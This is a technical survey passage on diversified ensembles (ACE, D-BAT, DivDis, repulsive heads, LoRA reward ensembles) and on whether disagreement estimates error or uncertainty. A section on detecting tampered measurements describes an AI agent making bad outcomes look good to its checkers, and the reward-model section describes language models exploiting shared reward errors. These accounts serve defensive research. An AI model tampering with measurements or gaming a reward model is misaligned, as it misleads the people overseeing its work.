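In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) let the user set how much disagreement to require. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) needs a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the candidate rules differ. With two rules and two classes, the mix rate is 100% minus the shortcut's accuracy on all the unlabelled inputs.

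In the two-class case, two heads on a shared network fit the labelled data. They can disagree in two ways, because the first may choose class 0 and the second class 1, or the reverse. For the first pattern, ACE calculates

probability that the first head says 0 × probability that the second says 1

for every unlabelled input in the batch and selects the k inputs with the highest values. It then trains the heads on these inputs as if 0 and 1 were their correct labels:

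loss = (1/k) × Σ [−log p₁(0) − log p₂(1)].

A second term does the same for the reverse pattern. Unlabelled inputs that neither term selects add nothing to the loss. If the first head gives class 0 a probability of 0.8 on a selected input and the second gives class 1 a probability of 0.6, that input contributes 0.22 + 0.51 = 0.73. The contribution falls to zero as both heads become certain of these classes.

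Suppose a batch of 100 stacked images has 80 that show the familiar combinations, ten that show a zero above a truck and ten that show a one above a car. With a lower bound of 20%, ACE selects ten images for each pattern. One head that confidently uses the digit and another that confidently uses the vehicle would have a loss of zero. D-BAT would penalise the same pair for agreeing on the 80 familiar images, and DivDis would penalise it because the two heads' answers aren't independent.

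If the user set the bound at 50%, ACE would need 25 images for each pattern. Only ten fit each one, so ACE would also push one head towards a wrong answer on 30 familiar images. A bound of 10% would be safe for this pair, but it would require disagreement on only ten images in total, so the heads would be under less pressure to learn different rules.

Daniels and colleagues proved that the intended pair of rules has the lowest possible loss if the bound for each pattern doesn't exceed its true share. Other pairs can have the same loss. With DivDis, the intended pair has the lowest loss only when the rules are independent on the new data, and with D-BAT only when they differ everywhere. Daniels and colleagues also point out that the intended pair has the lowest loss in ordinary training, which never penalises the right rules but doesn't steer the members towards them.

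Training starts with a bound of zero and raises it gradually, so ACE begins with the inputs on which the heads already disagree most and amplifies that disagreement. If this small initial disagreement comes from something irrelevant, such as blurred digits, ACE could amplify the irrelevant difference. Training towards definite labels also discourages boundaries like DivDis's diagonal line, which passes through the middle of the new quarters. A head whose boundary ran through a cluster of selected inputs would make uncertain predictions on them and have a high loss.

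### Setting the share without labels

The user may know the mix rate from experience. If not, Daniels and colleagues suggest training with a range of bounds and comparing the resulting losses on held-out labelled and unlabelled data. ACE averages over the selected inputs, so the loss should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rise. The user picks the highest bound before the rise.

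The rise was clear on two data sets of stacked images but less clear on photographs of birds and faces. The researchers chose their threshold for a significant rise knowing the true mix rate and the test results, and they describe it as somewhat ad hoc. They haven't yet shown that a user without labels could reliably choose the bound on a new task.

One experiment compared ACE with D-BAT and DivDis on six tasks (four with images, one with text and one with points in a square) at mix rates from 10% to 100%. Each head was matched to a rule using the test labels, and the score was the accuracy on both rules. With a bound of 10%, ACE did best at a mix rate of 10% but lost accuracy as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% and above but poorly at lower rates. A well-chosen bound therefore helps, but ACE is still sensitive to the mix rate.

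Another test used the original Waterbirds data, whose training set includes a few exceptions to the shortcut. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

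With the higher bound, ACE separated the two rules best, with one head learning the bird and the other the background. On the bird rule alone, ACE's advantage over DivDis was within the variation between runs. D-BAT's accuracy on birds varied by about 19 points between runs and was far below what Pagliardini and colleagues reported for Waterbirds. When the researchers trained the first D-BAT member on background labels, the second member reached 89.6% on birds. This suggests that D-BAT failed because its first member hadn't learned a clean shortcut.

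### Detecting tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a safety problem in which an AI agent may tamper with the measurements people use to check its work. In the trusted data, the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" always agree. In the untrusted data, the agent may have made a bad outcome look good, and a detector has to tell real successes from fake ones.

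In this benchmark, the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the researchers could specify the disagreement more precisely for ACE, using only the pattern in which the outcome is bad and the measurements look good. They set the bound at 10%, which was also roughly the share of fake successes.

Small language models were tested on two tasks, one about guarding a diamond in a vault and one using generated stories. The best method looks for cases where several measurements contradict one another. It ranked a real success above a fake one with probability 0.985 on the diamond task and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of that score on the diamond task. On the stories, ACE scored lower than the best method but clearly above the simple baselines, and it outperformed DivDis on both tasks.

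ACE didn't use contradictions between measurements, so it might still help with an agent that tampers with all the measurements consistently, though the experiment did not test such an agent. A user who didn't know the share of fakes would have to estimate the bound.

### The CoinRun experiment

An earlier method with the same name learned goals instead of labels. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for collecting a coin in a level full of obstacles. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same rewards. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) then placed the coin at random and counted how often each agent collected it in 50,000 new levels.

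A standard agent succeeded in 59.1% of the levels, only slightly more often than a program that moved right and jumped at random, which succeeded in 55.5%. The ACE agent first explored 50 of the new levels without rewards, and the method produced two possible goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and going right. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals succeeded in 65.4% of levels. When a person looked at one image for each goal and chose the coin, the agent succeeded in 71.7%.

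These results show how one human answer can settle a question that the training data left open. But Armstrong and colleagues used their proprietary algorithm and did not publish its loss, so others can't tell whether it matched the 2025 version. They also didn't compare it with D-BAT or DivDis. The agent that reached 71.7% had trained for a further 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, and no standard agent had the same extra training. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from that training, but it can't all have, because the ACE agent turned back for coins that the standard agent ignored.

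### What each method assumes about the new data

The methods differ most in what the unlabelled data must contain for their disagreement to fall in the right place.

| Method | Assumption about the unlabelled data |
|---|---|
| ERD | Some inputs are new, and the network can tell them from familiar ones |
| D-BAT | The first member's rule is wrong on nearly every input |
| DivDis | The right rule and the shortcut give independent answers |
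| ACE | The rules differ on at least the share of inputs that the user sets |

ACE's assumption is the weakest of the last three, because almost any collection satisfies it if the bound is set low enough. But setting the bound far below the true mix rate loses much of the benefit. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE's heads can also meet the bound by disagreeing over an unrelated feature. D-BAT and DivDis have the same problem.

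A few labels would help a user choose between these methods. If an ordinary network has learned the shortcut, its accuracy on a random sample of the new data estimates how often the shortcut gives the right label on that data. With 30 labels, the standard error is at most about 9 percentage points, small enough to distinguish data that suit D-BAT from data that suit DivDis. Benoit and colleagues suggest using such an estimate to mix the two methods' losses, or collecting unlabelled data to suit the chosen loss.

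## Ensembles that share one network

DivDis and ACE train their members as heads on one shared network, which avoids most of the extra storage and computation that a full ensemble needs. Five separate networks need five times as much of both as one network, and a method that compares members during training has to hold them all in memory at once. Full ensembles of large models are also harder to diversify, because developers usually start from a single pretrained model. Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* that a plain ensemble relies on different starting weights and does worse when every member starts from the same pretrained ones.

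Separate heads are the alternative that needs the fewest computing resources. The shared part of the network, or backbone, turns an input into a list of features once, and each head computes its own prediction from those features. Ten linear heads on a Wide ResNet with 640 features and ten classes have 64,100 weights in total, compared with about 36 million in the backbone.

Members can also differ inside the network. Each member can have its own adapter, a small trainable addition to a pretrained model. The common version, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 12,288 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. Members can instead have their own normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values, and share almost everything else.

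*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (Şuteu and Şerban, 2026) compares the sizes of four-member ensembles built from an image transformer with about 86 million weights. Four full copies have 343.5 million weights in total, four members with LoRA adapters have 88.5 million, and four with their own normalisation layers have 86.2 million. The last two need less storage than full copies but no less computation, because each member still needs its own pass through the network.

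### What shared features rule out

Write φ(x) for the features that the backbone computes from input x, and gₘ for head m. If φ(x) = φ(x′), then

gₘ(φ(x)) = gₘ(φ(x′)) for every head m.

The heads can differ from each other, but they differ by the same amount on both inputs.

Shah and colleagues built images by stacking a digit above a vehicle. If the backbone has learned only the digit, it might compute the features (2, 1) both for a familiar zero above a car and for a new zero above a truck. A head with weights (1, 0) then scores both images 2, and a head with weights (−1, 1) scores both −1. The heads disagree equally on the two images, and if training makes them agree on the familiar one, they agree on the new one too. A term that rewards disagreement on the new image therefore works against the fit to the familiar one, however the user weights it. Heads with many layers have the same problem.

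Ensemble members that share a network also struggle to disagree on a new input when its features are nearly identical to those of a training input. If the features differ by 0.01, a linear head needs weights of size 300 to change its score by 3. Researchers call this merging of different inputs "feature collapse". Adapters and normalisation layers can sometimes undo it because they change how the network computes its features, but they can't recover information lost before the layer where the members begin to differ.

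Some training techniques make collapse less likely. Residual connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, and spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch distances. Together they aim for

c × input distance ≤ feature distance ≤ C × input distance.

With c = 0.1, two inputs 5 apart have features at least 0.5 apart. Mixing images during training can also help. Steger and colleagues give the example of a network that tells zeros from ones by looking for a straight line. Joining the top of a zero to the bottom of a one produces something like a seven, and training on such images pushes the network to learn finer features.

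### Repulsion between heads

Steger and colleagues applied the kernel repulsion of D'Angelo and Fortuin to linear heads on a frozen backbone. They argue that earlier function-space methods often did worse than plain ensembles because those methods compared members on the wrong inputs. They suggest using unlabelled images from other sources instead or, if there are none, training images with their patches shuffled to remove the shapes that identify the class.

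One experiment used a Wide ResNet with ten heads, trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives the chance that an unfamiliar image causes more disagreement, measured by mutual information, than a familiar one. "Other photographs" are from Tiny ImageNet, the unfamiliar image set that most resembles the training data.

| What pushes the members apart | Other photographs | Scenes | Textures | House numbers |
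|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Distance between weights | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Outputs on training images | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Outputs on other photographs | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Outputs on textures | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Outputs on shuffled training images | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Nothing (five separate networks) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

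Repulsion on the training images reduced detection almost to chance. The heads were still 80.6% accurate, so they presumably spread their probabilities on familiar images but rarely changed the label they chose. Repulsion between weights had no measurable effect.

Repulsion on textures improved detection of house numbers from 0.86 to 0.96, so its effect carried over to a kind of image the heads had not trained on. But it made the other photographs harder to detect. In a similar test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, heads that repelled each other on random noise detected noise perfectly, while detection of house numbers fell from 0.931 to 0.897. The choice of disagreement inputs evidently matters as much for heads as for separate networks.

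The backbone also affects where the heads disagree. Steger and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits. An ambiguous digit should cause little disagreement, because more data would not settle its label, while a letter should cause a lot. Heads on a ResNet-18, trained to disagree on letters, disagreed more on a new letter than on an ambiguous digit with probability 0.981. For heads on LeNet, a much smaller network, the probability was only 0.871, although they were also trained to disagree on letters. LeNet's features may partly merge letters with digits, which would explain the lower figure, but LeNet also provides only 84 features, compared with 512 for the ResNet.

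### Different weights, similar outputs

In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) measured how much penalising similar weights changes the heads' predictions. They trained 32 linear heads on a small image network and penalised the squared cosine between the heads' weights. Weight diversity (one minus the average absolute cosine) rose from 0.037 to 0.981, so the heads' weights were almost perpendicular.

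The heads' outputs remained close together. In a comparison of ten heads with ten separate networks, the variance of predictions on familiar images was 0.00005 for the heads and 0.022 for the separate networks, about 400 times as large. Members with perpendicular weights can easily give equal outputs, as when one scores the stacked training images by the digit alone and the other by the vehicle alone.

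Gillis and colleagues therefore gave each head a small intermediate layer and penalised correlations between the values that these layers compute on the training data. For two heads with one intermediate value each, centred on zero, the penalty is

½ × [(variance₁ − 1)² + (variance₂ − 1)² + 2 × covariance²].

The covariance penalty is 1 for two identical values with variance 1 and zero for two uncorrelated values. With this penalty, the variance of the predictions rose to 0.0093, about 40% of the variance for separate networks. The penalty uses training images, as Steger and colleagues' unsuccessful version did. It may do less harm than theirs because it acts on intermediate values, which can differ even when the final predictions agree.

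The increased variance improved detection only on the stronger backbones. The table compares the two penalties, again using mutual information. Near OOD inputs are photographs from other classes, and far OOD inputs are mostly images of house numbers. The test data differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Backbone (accuracy) | Near: weights | Near: covariance | Far: weights | Far: covariance |
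|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (81%) | 0.644 | 0.591 | 0.679 | 0.605 |
| ResNet-18 (94%) | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.892 | 0.912 |
| Wide ResNet (95%) | 0.878 | 0.881 | 0.922 | 0.946 |

On the small network, the covariance penalty raised the variance of predictions about 170-fold but made detection worse. On the features of a pretrained language model, it lowered the near-detection score from 0.773 to 0.752. Gillis and colleagues conclude that added diversity helps detection only if the features are good enough. Training the Wide ResNet to resist adversarial attacks lowered its accuracy and reduced its far-detection score from 0.946 to between 0.893 and 0.919.

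Too strong a penalty also hurt detection on a good backbone. Near and far detection on the ResNet-18 fell to 0.765 and 0.833 when the penalty was eight times as strong as the best setting, although the heads became even more diverse.

For detection alone, the covariance heads added little to what the ResNet-18 backbone already provided, and simpler detectors roughly matched or beat them. The confidence of a single ordinary network scored 0.859 on near inputs and 0.909 on far ones, practically the same as the heads. A method that measures the distance from a new input's features to those of the training images scored higher than both, at 0.887 and 0.934.

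### Separating the backbone's share of disagreement

Şuteu and Şerban give each member its own scale between 0 and 1 for every feature in the normalisation layers, so a member can nearly switch a feature off. To keep the members from choosing the same scales, they compare the scales s₁ to s_M that M members assign to one feature and add

λ × Σ log pₘ, where pₘ = exp(sₘ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ),

to the loss. The strength is λ, and τ is called the temperature. With two equal scales, the sum of the logs is −1.39 at any temperature. With scales of 0.9 and 0.1, it is −1.54 at τ = 1 and −8.00 at τ = 0.1. A low temperature therefore rewards members much more for relying on different features. On CIFAR-100, an intermediate temperature gave the best balance between accuracy and calibration.

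They then ask what kind of disagreement such an ensemble can express. In an imagined ensemble whose members vary in both the backbone and the scales, mutual information splits exactly into two parts:

total = part due to the backbone + part due to the scales, given the backbone.

Suppose there are two backbones, each with two sets of scales. If both members on backbone A give a class a probability of 0.9 and both on backbone B give it 0.1, the total disagreement is 0.53 bits, all from the backbones. Backbone A alone would show no disagreement. If instead each backbone had one member at 0.9 and one at 0.1, all 0.53 bits would come from the scales, and either backbone alone would show it.

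Şuteu and Şerban expect the backbone's part to be small on corrupted versions of familiar images, which the backbone can still represent, and large on OOD inputs. An ensemble with one backbone should then have low calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) on corrupted images but detect OOD inputs poorly. They tested this with four-member ensembles on pretrained image transformers.

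| Members on ImageNet | Calibration error | Near detection | Far detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 4.1% | 0.790 | 0.881 |
| Separately fine-tuned networks | 1.3% | 0.802 | 0.902 |
| LoRA adapters | 6.1% | 0.809 | 0.918 |
| Normalisation scales | 1.1% | 0.780 | 0.892 |

The prediction about calibration held. Under the most severe corruption, the single network's calibration error grew to 9.6%, while the ensemble with varied scales stayed at 1.7%. The ensemble was worse than the single network at near detection, as expected, but slightly better at far detection.

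But the experiment doesn't isolate the backbone's effect. The separately fine-tuned networks all started from the same pretrained checkpoint, so no ensemble in the comparison had independent backbones. The adapters had the best detection even with a frozen backbone, perhaps because their large random starting values changed the network's computation more than the scales did. Şuteu and Şerban acknowledge both points.

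Their experiments without pretraining offer somewhat better evidence. They compared their method with Packed Ensembles, which divides one network into smaller networks that share no weights. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, going from 2 members to 16 lowered the packed ensemble's accuracy from 80.6% to 74.9%, because each member became so small, but raised its detection score from 0.829 to 0.842. With their method's varied scales, accuracy rose from 79.5% to 81.6% while detection stayed near 0.80. Separate feature extractors seem to help detection even when each one is worse, although the scores varied by one to two points between runs.

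A Wide ResNet with varied scales gave the opposite result, scoring 0.826 at detecting unfamiliar images, compared with 0.679 for a deep ensemble whose results came from an earlier paper. So one backbone can be enough if the members help to shape it during training, and we can't tell from the architecture alone how large a part the backbone plays.

### Adapters trained together

Members with LoRA adapters normally differ only in the adapters' random starting values. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models*, make them interact during training. For K members the loss on a labelled example is

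average loss of the members + α × diversity loss between them,

where α sets how strongly the members should differ. The method learns a distribution over adapters from which the user can later draw members independently. It also looks for adapters whose loss stays low when their weights change slightly, since such solutions tend to generalise better. The framework could use other small additions, such as learned prompts (trainable inputs placed before the real ones), but the experiments use LoRA.

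Pham and colleagues prove a bound on the expected loss over new examples. It combines the worst training loss near the learned adapters with a term that grows with the number of members and shrinks with the number of training examples. The bound applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't cover OOD inputs. The diversity loss is also computed on labelled examples from that source, and Steger and colleagues found that repulsion between outputs on such examples was harmful. The method outperformed its baselines on an image classification benchmark and on commonsense reasoning with LLaMA-2, a language model. These results measure task performance, so they don't show whether the adapters disagree where they are wrong.

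### Reward models for language models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to earn high scores. This training moves the answers away from those in the reward model's training data. If every member of an ensemble of reward models overrates the same kind of answer, using their average or lowest score will not prevent the language model from exploiting the error. For example, if an answer deserves a 5 and three members give it 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1, the lowest score is still 2.9 too high, and the members barely disagree.

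*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) compared ensembles of reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately from different random seeds. Both kinds worked better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles generalised better. But language models still learned to exploit both kinds, because all the members of an ensemble made similar errors. Separate pretraining on the same data evidently reduces shared errors but doesn't remove them.

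More varied models may not solve this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 language models. On one benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. These were general language models, so the figures may not apply to reward models.

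In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead trained a reward model's LoRA adapters to differ. They placed the adapters' matrices side by side and maximised the nuclear norm of the result, which tends to be larger when the matrices point in different directions. They then lowered the reward for answers on which the members disagreed, and report that this reduced the language model's exploitation of reward errors. However, the diversity term acts on weights, and adapters with very different weights could still overrate the same answers. The heads that Gillis and colleagues trained gave almost identical predictions even though they were nearly perpendicular.

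## What disagreement can prove about error

Some facts about disagreement hold for every ensemble, however the user trained it. When the prediction is a number, the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction μ on an input with true value y is

(μ − y)² = average of the members' squared errors − variance between members.

If two members predict 4 and 6 and the truth is 0, their squared errors are 16 and 36, which average 26. The variance of their predictions is 1. The ensemble predicts the mean, 5, so its squared error is 25, or 26 − 1.

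The table adds two cases in which a training term has pushed the same members apart, to 0 and 10.

| Predictions | Truth | Average member error | Variance | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 0 | 26 | 1 | 25 |
| 0 and 10 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 and 10 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The variance is 25 times as large in the second row as in the first, but the ensemble's error is the same. In the third row the variance is still 25, and the ensemble is exactly right. The variance depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't change with the true value.

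The squared error of the average prediction can't be negative, so the identity implies that the members' average squared error is at least as large as the variance of their predictions. This bound can be computed without labels. If two members predict 0 and 10, their average squared error is at least 25, whatever the true value is. But the bound applies to the members' average error, and users normally rely on the average prediction, whose error could be zero.

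A method that adds the same spread everywhere can't help a user separate right predictions from wrong ones. If an ensemble is right on one input and off by 5 on another, and the variance is 1 on both, raising both variances to 25 leaves the two inputs looking equally uncertain. The added spread helps only if it is larger on the second input.

### Counting errors in classification

When two classifiers disagree on an input that has two possible classes, exactly one of them is wrong. If they give different labels to 300 of 1,000 inputs, they make 300 errors between them on those inputs. The worse one makes at least 150 of those errors, so its error rate is at least 15%.

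The count doesn't identify the worse classifier, and it puts no limit on errors among the other 700 inputs. Both classifiers may be right on all of those or wrong on all, so their average error rate could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. With more than two classes, both can also be wrong where they disagree, so the upper limit rises to 100% while the lower limit stays at 15%.

Two classifiers that each have an error rate of 10% can disagree on as few as 0% of inputs, if they make identical errors, or as many as 20%, if their errors never overlap. To infer an error rate from a disagreement rate, one therefore needs to know how much the errors overlap.

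### When the disagreement rate equals the error rate

Natural disagreement is often close to the error rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image networks and compared the networks' test error with the share of test images on which each pair disagreed. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

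| What differs between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.098 |
| Order of the training data | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.101 |
| Training data | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.049 |
| Training data and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.044 |

Two networks trained on the same images disagreed on about 30% of the test images, only about 3 percentage points below their error rate. The disagreement rate also tracked small changes in error when the researchers varied settings such as width, depth and batch size.

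Jiang and colleagues traced this to calibration. Imagine training a very large number of networks in the same way to tell cats from dogs, and take all the images that 80% of them label "cat". The condition is that 80% of those images really show cats, and that the same match holds for every other percentage and for every class. On these images, a network chosen at random is wrong about a fifth of the cats and four fifths of the dogs, so its expected error is

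0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Two networks chosen at random give different labels with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.32. If only half of the images showed cats, the expected error would be 0.5, but the disagreement would stay at 0.32 because the networks' labels would not change.

The researchers proved that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, if the condition, or a weaker version that averages over the classes, holds on the test inputs. When the weaker version holds only approximately, the gap between the rates is at most the calibration error in the table's last column. The actual gaps were about a third of that limit or less.

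The equality concerns rates over a whole collection of inputs and usually fails on individual ones. In the cat example, the expected error is 0.2 on each cat and 0.8 on each dog, never 0.32. Nakkiran and Bansal, whose earlier work Jiang and colleagues build on, found that disagreement is higher than error on many real inputs and lower on many others, and that the differences roughly cancel. A disagreement rate may therefore estimate how often a model is wrong without showing which inputs it gets wrong.

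Disagreement can also match error after some changes in the data. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

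### The circularity objection

To estimate error without labels, a user has to know that the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, but checking calibration requires labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular for this reason and point out that anyone with the labels could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the criticism.

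Kirsch and Gal found that calibration does not carry over from familiar data to unfamiliar data. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. On both test sets, calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the data is unfamiliar or the networks disagree, which is when a user would most want it.

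Their results also partly support the original finding. The gap between error and disagreement levelled off as disagreement grew, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. The calibration measures don't explain this pattern, so it may not hold on other data sets.

Kirsch and Gal also simplified the proof, which makes it clearer that disagreement can equal error without measuring epistemic uncertainty. The proof uses only the probability that the whole ensemble gives to each class, so it also applies to a single network that draws its labels at random from its own probabilities. Suppose such a network gives "seven" a probability of 0.7 and "one" a probability of 0.3 for a set of ambiguous digits, and these are the true frequencies. Two random labels for the same digit differ 42% of the time, and each is wrong 42% of the time. This uncertainty is not epistemic, because more data would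 not reduce the ambiguity.

### Why induced disagreement may break the equality

Jiang and colleagues' theorem applies whatever makes the members differ, including a term added for that purpose, but it requires the members to be independent draws from one training procedure. D-BAT, DivDis, ACE and repulsive ensembles don't meet this requirement because they train members in response to one another. For example, if a D-BAT pair disagrees on every input in a two-class task, its disagreement rate is 100% but its average error is 50%, whatever the labels are.

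Anchored ensembles and randomized prior functions keep the members independent, but the members may not be calibrated. In the earlier example with Shah and colleagues' stacked images, 24% of members answered "truck" for a zero above a truck at one scale of the prior function, so two random members would disagree about 36% of the time. At a tenth of that scale, practically none answered "truck", and two random members would almost never disagree. A typical member's error at the larger scale is 24% if the digit determines the label and 76% if the vehicle does. At the smaller scale, it is close to 0% or 100%, respectively.

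The user could adjust the scale until the members' votes matched the labels, but only with labelled images of this kind. On the training images, every member cancels its prior function at either scale, so those images give almost no evidence about which scale is right. Ordinary ensembles aren't guaranteed to be calibrated either, but researchers have measured their calibration many times on familiar data. Those measurements no longer apply once a user adds a term that changes the members' votes.

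### The Bayesian defence

Bayesian statistics offers a different justification, which doesn't depend on measured calibration. Where the data carry no information, the posterior is the same as the prior, so the ensemble members should spread exactly as widely as the prior. Pearce and colleagues proved that anchoring achieves this for individual weights that the data leave unconstrained. Randomized prior functions achieve it for predictions in linear models.

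If the prior is right, this spread matches the expected error. In the earlier two-state model with prior variance 1, a large ensemble's predictions at the unobserved state B have mean 0 and variance 1. If the true values at B, over many problems of this kind, are also normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error of the average prediction is 1 as well.

If the true values have a variance of 4, the ensemble's variance is still 1, which understates its expected squared error by a factor of four. No observation at A can correct this, because A and B have separate weights. The defence therefore depends on how well the user can justify the prior. Even with a justified prior, the variance matches the squared error only on average over many problems, and the squared error at B on any one problem could be far from 1.

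People rarely choose a neural network's prior because they believe it. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) fitted the same network to a simple curve under two normal priors, one of which gave wider networks a smaller weight variance. Both fits matched the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly.

### Exact inference need not flag unfamiliar inputs

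D'Angelo and Henning question the broader assumption that the members of a perfect Bayesian ensemble would disagree on unfamiliar inputs. In their counterexample, the prior allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data show which one is right, no uncertainty remains, even far from the data.

In this example, the remaining function is correct everywhere, so the user can trust it even on unfamiliar inputs. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a separate problem from detecting wrong predictions. Trust in the remaining function is misplaced when the prior excludes the correct one. For example, a model that can represent only digit rules would become just as certain about a task that is really about vehicles.

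Some priors do produce uncertainty that grows away from the data. In a Gaussian process, the posterior variance at a new input x is

prior variance at x − a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training inputs.

With a commonly used kernel in which similarity depends only on distance, the prior variance is the same everywhere. The second term then roughly estimates how densely the training inputs lie around x, so the uncertainty is high where there are few of them. Even for this kernel, the approximation is likely to be inaccurate when inputs have many dimensions.

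Ordinary networks imply other kernels. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero when their input is negative) and no bias terms, the prior variance is proportional to the sum of the squared input values. Halving the brightness of every pixel cuts the variance to a quarter, and a black image has zero variance. Observing data never raises the variance in a Gaussian process, so a dim image can have low uncertainty just because it is dim. Bias terms add a constant to the variance but don't remove this dependence on brightness.

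D'Angelo and Henning saw the consequences in exact calculations with 1,000 training images of two handwritten digits. The least uncertain picture of clothing had a much lower uncertainty than the most uncertain test image of the familiar digits, which proves that the two groups can overlap, but not that they often do. On low-dimensional data, small networks that they sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved much like the infinitely wide ones, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to infinite width. They say that the benchmarks in some papers, including D'Angelo's own on repulsive ensembles, create the false impression that the true posterior is good at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

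Better prior knowledge can reduce disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. When the data came from a repeating curve, a prior that favoured repeating functions had a mean squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the distance-based kernel, though both figures varied a lot between runs. The repeating prior also gave confident predictions far outside the data. That confidence is justified if the curve keeps repeating, but a user couldn't use it to detect unfamiliar inputs.

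### Disagreement as the effect of a larger model

Ordinary ensembles don't sample from a deliberately chosen prior, so their spread may need another interpretation. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) derived one for random-feature models, which are networks whose hidden layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the output layer. Each ensemble member has more hidden units than training examples and fits the examples exactly, with the smallest output weights that can do so.

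They proved, under mild conditions on the random features, that the average of infinitely many such members makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. The variance between members is their average squared distance from that average, so

variance between members = expected (member's prediction − infinitely wide model's prediction)².

The variance among members measures how much we should expect a member's prediction to change if the model were much larger. Suppose two members predict 4 and 6, and the infinitely wide model predicts 5. The variance is 1, which reflects only the members' distance from 5. If the true value is 0, the infinitely wide model is also off by 5, and the variance doesn't include that error.

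The Bayesian interpretation returns in a special case. If the features follow a normal distribution, the variance at an input is

(Gaussian process posterior variance) × (a constant for the data set) / (D − N − 1),

where D is the number of hidden units and N the number of training examples. The ensemble then ranks inputs by uncertainty exactly as the Gaussian process does, but the size of the variance depends on the width. With 6 examples, going from 200 hidden units to 393 halves it, although the user has learned nothing new about the task.

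For other features, the ranking can change as well. In an example with 6 training points and 200 ReLU features, Dern and colleagues found that the ensemble's variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process's across the range of inputs. They conclude that ensemble variance generally has no conventional interpretation as uncertainty, and they urge caution when safety depends on it.

The proof doesn't cover networks that learn their features, as most networks do. Experiments on housing prices with ordinary networks showed a similar but weaker pattern: once the members were wide enough, large ensembles made nearly the same predictions as one large network. The theorem also assumes that the members differ only in their random features. A prior function adds a difference that remains however wide the members become, so the capacity interpretation applies to natural disagreement but not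 to ensembles with prior functions.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, view natural disagreement more favourably. They split epistemic uncertainty into a part due to which examples happened to be in the training set and a part due to randomness in training. A deep ensemble captures only the second part, though this was usually the larger one in their experiments. They prove that an estimator that also resamples the data converges to the Bayesian mutual information.

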